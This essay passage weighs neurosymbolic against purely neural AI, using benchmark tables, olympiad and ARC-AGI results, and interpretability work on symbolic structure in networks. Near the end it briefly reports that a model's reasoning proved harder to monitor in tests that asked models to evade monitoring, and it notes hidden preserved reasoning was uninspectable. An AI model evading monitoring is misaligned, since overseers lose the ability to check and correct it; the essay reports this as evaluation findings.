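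Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, argued that AI companies had quietly conceded the need for a symbolic engine by giving their models a Python interpreter. His main evidence was a chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many fields. More training brought smaller and smaller gains, while tools raised the scores sharply.

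In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus describes a robot experiment by Duggan, Lorang, Lu and Scheutz at Tufts University. He reports that a hybrid with a symbolic planner solved a three-block Tower of Hanoi in 95% of attempts, against 34% for the best purely neural system. On a four-block version that neither kind of system had seen, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural systems in none. The hybrid also used nearly a hundred times less energy. But its designers built it for this kind of task, and Marcus would prefer a general system that works out for itself what each task needs.

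*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then leveled off, and general methods that could use more computing power overtook these programs. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Sutton sees the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, building a component by hand is a poor use of effort, because computing gets cheaper and a general method will eventually do the same job better.

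Much of the history of hybrids supports Sutton. General-purpose models have largely replaced single-task networks and small, hand-designed languages. Sutton still held his view in 2025, when Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* quoted him as saying "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Most AI researchers seem to disagree. The same article cites a survey of a large AI association in which the vast majority of members thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence.

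### What counts as neurosymbolic?

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as neurosymbolic. Marcus quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who considers it obvious that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. By that definition, nearly every leading assistant qualifies.

In his essay, Sutton objects only to knowledge that people put in by hand, not to symbols in general. He names learning and search as two methods that keep improving with more computing power. The search in the 1997 chess program was symbolic, since it applied the explicit rules of chess to explicit positions. Stockfish, the best chess program today, combines such a search with a neural network, so both men could claim it as support.

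A Python interpreter has no built-in knowledge of returns policies or chess. It runs whatever program the model writes, and the model learned from data how to write programs. This combination meets Chollet's definition and largely avoids the mistake Sutton describes. Cyc is a clear example of that mistake, because people wrote its knowledge by hand for four decades.

The definition can also become too broad to test. Marcus says a model borrows from the symbolic tradition if it tries several solutions and combines the results, or if developers train it on data generated by symbolic rules. Under that definition, hardly any success of a neural network could be evidence against his view. It is easier to test whether a particular model does better with a symbolic engine than without one.

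### The same models with and without tools

Developers often report scores on Humanity's Last Exam both with and without tools. The table combines figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the developers' own documents with figures for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 that the software company Vellum took from Anthropic. The last column gives the gain from tools as a share of the questions the model got wrong without them.

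| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 | 16% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 | 10% |

Tools helped every model, as Marcus would expect. But they helped the best models least, even relative to the number of errors left to fix, as Sutton would expect. Six models, five of them from one company, are too few to establish a trend.

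The gain is also a poor measure of what a symbolic engine adds. According to the summary page *Humanity's Last Exam*, Mythos Preview's tools included web search as well as code execution, and the system condensed the model's work when it grew long so the model could continue. A model can gain points by looking up an obscure fact, without calculating anything. The Grok 4 chart has the same problem if Grok's tools also included search.

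Programs seem to matter more when the task involves documents or precise shapes. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Fable 5 passed 29.8% of GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks with real PDF files. Better supporting software raised the score to 72.7%, and adding Python tools raised it to 87.6%. The supporting software contributed about three times as much as Python if all three scores use the same marking, but they may not, because he describes only the first as a strict pass rate. Python also helped all the models on BenchCAD, a test of computer-aided design.

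He and Wang's logic puzzles better isolate the engine's effect, because GPT-4o gained 43 points on them when given a solver and one worked example. But GPT-4o is now old, and nobody seems to have published an equally clean comparison for the leading models of late 2026.

### Proofs in English and proofs in Lean

The case for an engine can change quickly, as results from the International Mathematical Olympiad show. The Olympiad is a contest of six hard problems for school students. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the problems and finished one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean after people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days. In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) cited these systems in support of hybrids.

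A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, also solved five, with formal proofs. The Gemini and OpenAI results show that a symbolic engine was not necessary at the time of answering. Engines may have played a larger part in training, about which the companies disclosed little.

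Models have since improved on such contests. Mowshowitz reports that Claude Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which also requires full proofs.

A mathematician still had to read the English proofs line by line, whereas a proof checker had already verified the formal ones. That reading is manageable for six problems with known answers, but it becomes a serious burden when a model produces hundreds of new proofs that might each take a specialist days to read.

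### Puzzles with hidden rules

ARC-AGI, a series of tests that Chollet began in 2019, allows a more direct comparison of neural and symbolic methods. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so nobody can program the rules in advance, and a network has very few examples to learn from.

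Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, trained two networks with the same design on the same puzzles. One wrote a Python program for each puzzle's rule, and the other predicted the missing grid directly. The two networks solved different puzzles. Writing programs worked better when the rule needed exact calculation or combined several ideas, and direct prediction worked better when the rule depended on a vaguer visual impression. Together the networks did better than either did alone.

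By contrast, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) uses no neural network. Its system, AlexNot, searches for the program that best compresses the examples. A program that stores every colored square reproduces the examples but saves no space, while one that applies the underlying rule, such as "mirror the grid", is far shorter. AlexNot repeatedly alters its most promising programs, using hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search.

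These scores are from ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version of the benchmark. The NVARC result comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 contest, and the last two rows come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model.

| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Search for programs | 13.33% |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | Neural network | 24.03% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | Both | 31.53% |
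| Claude Fable 5.1 | General-purpose model | 90.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | General-purpose model | 95.0% |

AlexNot therefore scores far below the record. Its advantage is cost. Each puzzle takes 30 seconds on one ordinary processor core and costs $0.000035, which Case and Danger calculate is over 5,000 times cheaper than the top 2025 entries, whose scores were similar. The comparison is rough because AlexNot's 13.33% is on public puzzles and the 2025 scores are on private ones.

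The combined score suggests that the two systems solve partly different puzzles. If their successes were independent, at least one of them would solve about 34% of the puzzles, which is close to the 31.53% they achieved together. The three scores come from different sets of puzzles, so this is only a rough check. Case and Danger present AlexNot as evidence that symbolic search can contribute something at very low cost, but they do not want AI to return to purely symbolic methods.

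GPT-6 Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the grids with small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan contained the step "retract10 to2", an instruction to shorten the mechanism with color 10. The shorthand is in effect a small domain-specific language, but the model read the notes and chose the next move itself, without an engine to run them.

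Astra scored 62.7% at the highest reasoning setting when the system carried forward only the model's visible notes. When the system also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, the score at that setting rose to 98.6% and the cost fell by about a third. Better memory thus added 36 points, but it made the process harder to inspect because ARC Prize could read the notes and not the preserved reasoning.

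In a further setup where Astra could run code, it built its own tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find a path, then added programs to handle combat and moving patrols and to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize gives no score that would show how much the programs helped in this setup. Smaller models may depend on code more. ARC Prize (2026) awarded first place in an early round of its ARC-AGI-3 contest to a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

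### Symbols inside the network

Astra's shorthand is visible in its notes. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for symbolic structure in vectors, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent text.

Such a vector has to record the arrangement of words as well as the words themselves. Suppose "shop" is (1, 2) and "customer" is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) both for "The shop pays the customer" and for "The customer pays the shop". A tensor product representation, which the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987, avoids this by attaching each word to a role, such as subject or object. In the simplest case, each role gets its own column:

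| Sentence | Subject | Object |
|---|---|---|
| The shop pays the customer | (1, 2) | (3, 1) |
| The customer pays the shop | (3, 1) | (1, 2) |

In general, every role has a vector too, and the whole sentence becomes

*W*(Σ *f* ⊗ *r*) + *b*

Here *f* is the vector for a word and *r* the vector for its role. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. *W* then stretches and rotates the total, and *b* shifts it. After that, the columns are no longer visible, but the structure is still there.

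McCoy and colleagues tested whether real networks use something like this:

1. They chose a set of roles, such as "adjective describing the object".
2. They adjusted *f*, *r*, *W* and *b* until the formula matched the network's own vectors as closely as possible.
3. They replaced the network's vectors with the formula's and checked whether the network still answered correctly.

They did this most thoroughly with GPT-OSS-20b, an open model, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. With the best set of roles, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the model's own on every task.

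They could also edit the model's internal vectors directly. While GPT-OSS worked on −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the vectors for a 3 in that position and added the vectors for an 8. The model then answered −34, the correct result for −2 + 8 × −4, instead of −14. This type of edit worked 97.8% of the time, and 31 types of edit averaged 90.3%. The model's answers therefore depend on this structure, which nobody designed into it. Sutton could point out that the network learned the structure from data, and Marcus could point out that it needed symbols to succeed.

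However, the structure is only approximate. In a related test, a second network that reconstructed sentences from vectors was 71% accurate with GPT-OSS's real vectors and 96% accurate with the formula's versions, which suggests that the real ones contain a noisier form of the same pattern. McCoy and colleagues conclude that neural networks are nearly, but not fully, symbol systems.

Even so, a network is less dependable than a symbolic engine. GPT-OSS got only 76% of the syllogisms right, although its vectors fitted the formula well. The study describes how the model stores information but not how it calculates with it. The inputs were short and followed fixed patterns, and the researchers had to specify the roles themselves. A network may also form such structure only for combinations that appeared in its training data. McCoy and colleagues cite earlier networks that were trained on sentences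 with "hedgehog" only as the subject and often made mistakes when it was the object.

### Reasons that survive better models

Suppose a future model never made a mistake with the returns policy. The shop would still have reasons to use a program.

One reason to keep a symbolic engine is cost. GPT-6 Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If an order took 500 tokens of input and 200 of output, the model would cost 1.5 cents per order. That is trivial for five orders but comes to $15,000 for a million, while a database can apply the same rule to a million orders for almost nothing. Model prices will probably keep falling, but a large gap should remain because a processor can compare two numbers in a few instructions, while a large model does billions of calculations for every token.

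A symbolic engine is also faster on large inputs. To add up a column with a million rows, at ten tokens per row, a model would have to read 10 million tokens, which would cost $100 at Astra's price. A database can add up the column in about a second. A capable model would therefore write a query, much as an accountant who is good at arithmetic still uses a spreadsheet.

Proof may become more valuable as models improve. A strong model might find the shortest tour of Austria's nine provincial capitals without help, but its claim that no shorter tour exists is weaker evidence than a solver's proof. As models solve harder problems, fewer people can check their answers. Checking a difficult proof with a symbolic engine takes no more expertise than checking an easy one, although someone still has to confirm that the formal statement captures the intended problem.

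Audit is the other reason to keep a symbolic engine. A customer who disputes a refusal, or a regulator who investigates one, needs to know which rule the shop applied. Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs* describes research on hybrids for contracts and compliance, where verifiable reasoning is especially useful. A stored program stays as readable as it was when the model wrote it, but a model's written reasoning is a less dependable record and may be getting worse. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. It attributes this partly to Astra's ability to solve problems in fewer written steps.

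These reasons apply only to tasks that an engine can handle. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Engines may have helped create this gap, since developers can produce almost unlimited training exercises when a program can grade the answers. ARC-AGI-3 tasks are checkable, and ARC Prize notes that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

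An engine is therefore easiest to add where leading models already make the fewest mistakes. A program can confirm that the customer returned the lamp on day 30, but a good model would rarely get that wrong. It is harder to decide whether a kettle with limescale inside still counts as "unused", and no engine can check the model's answer.
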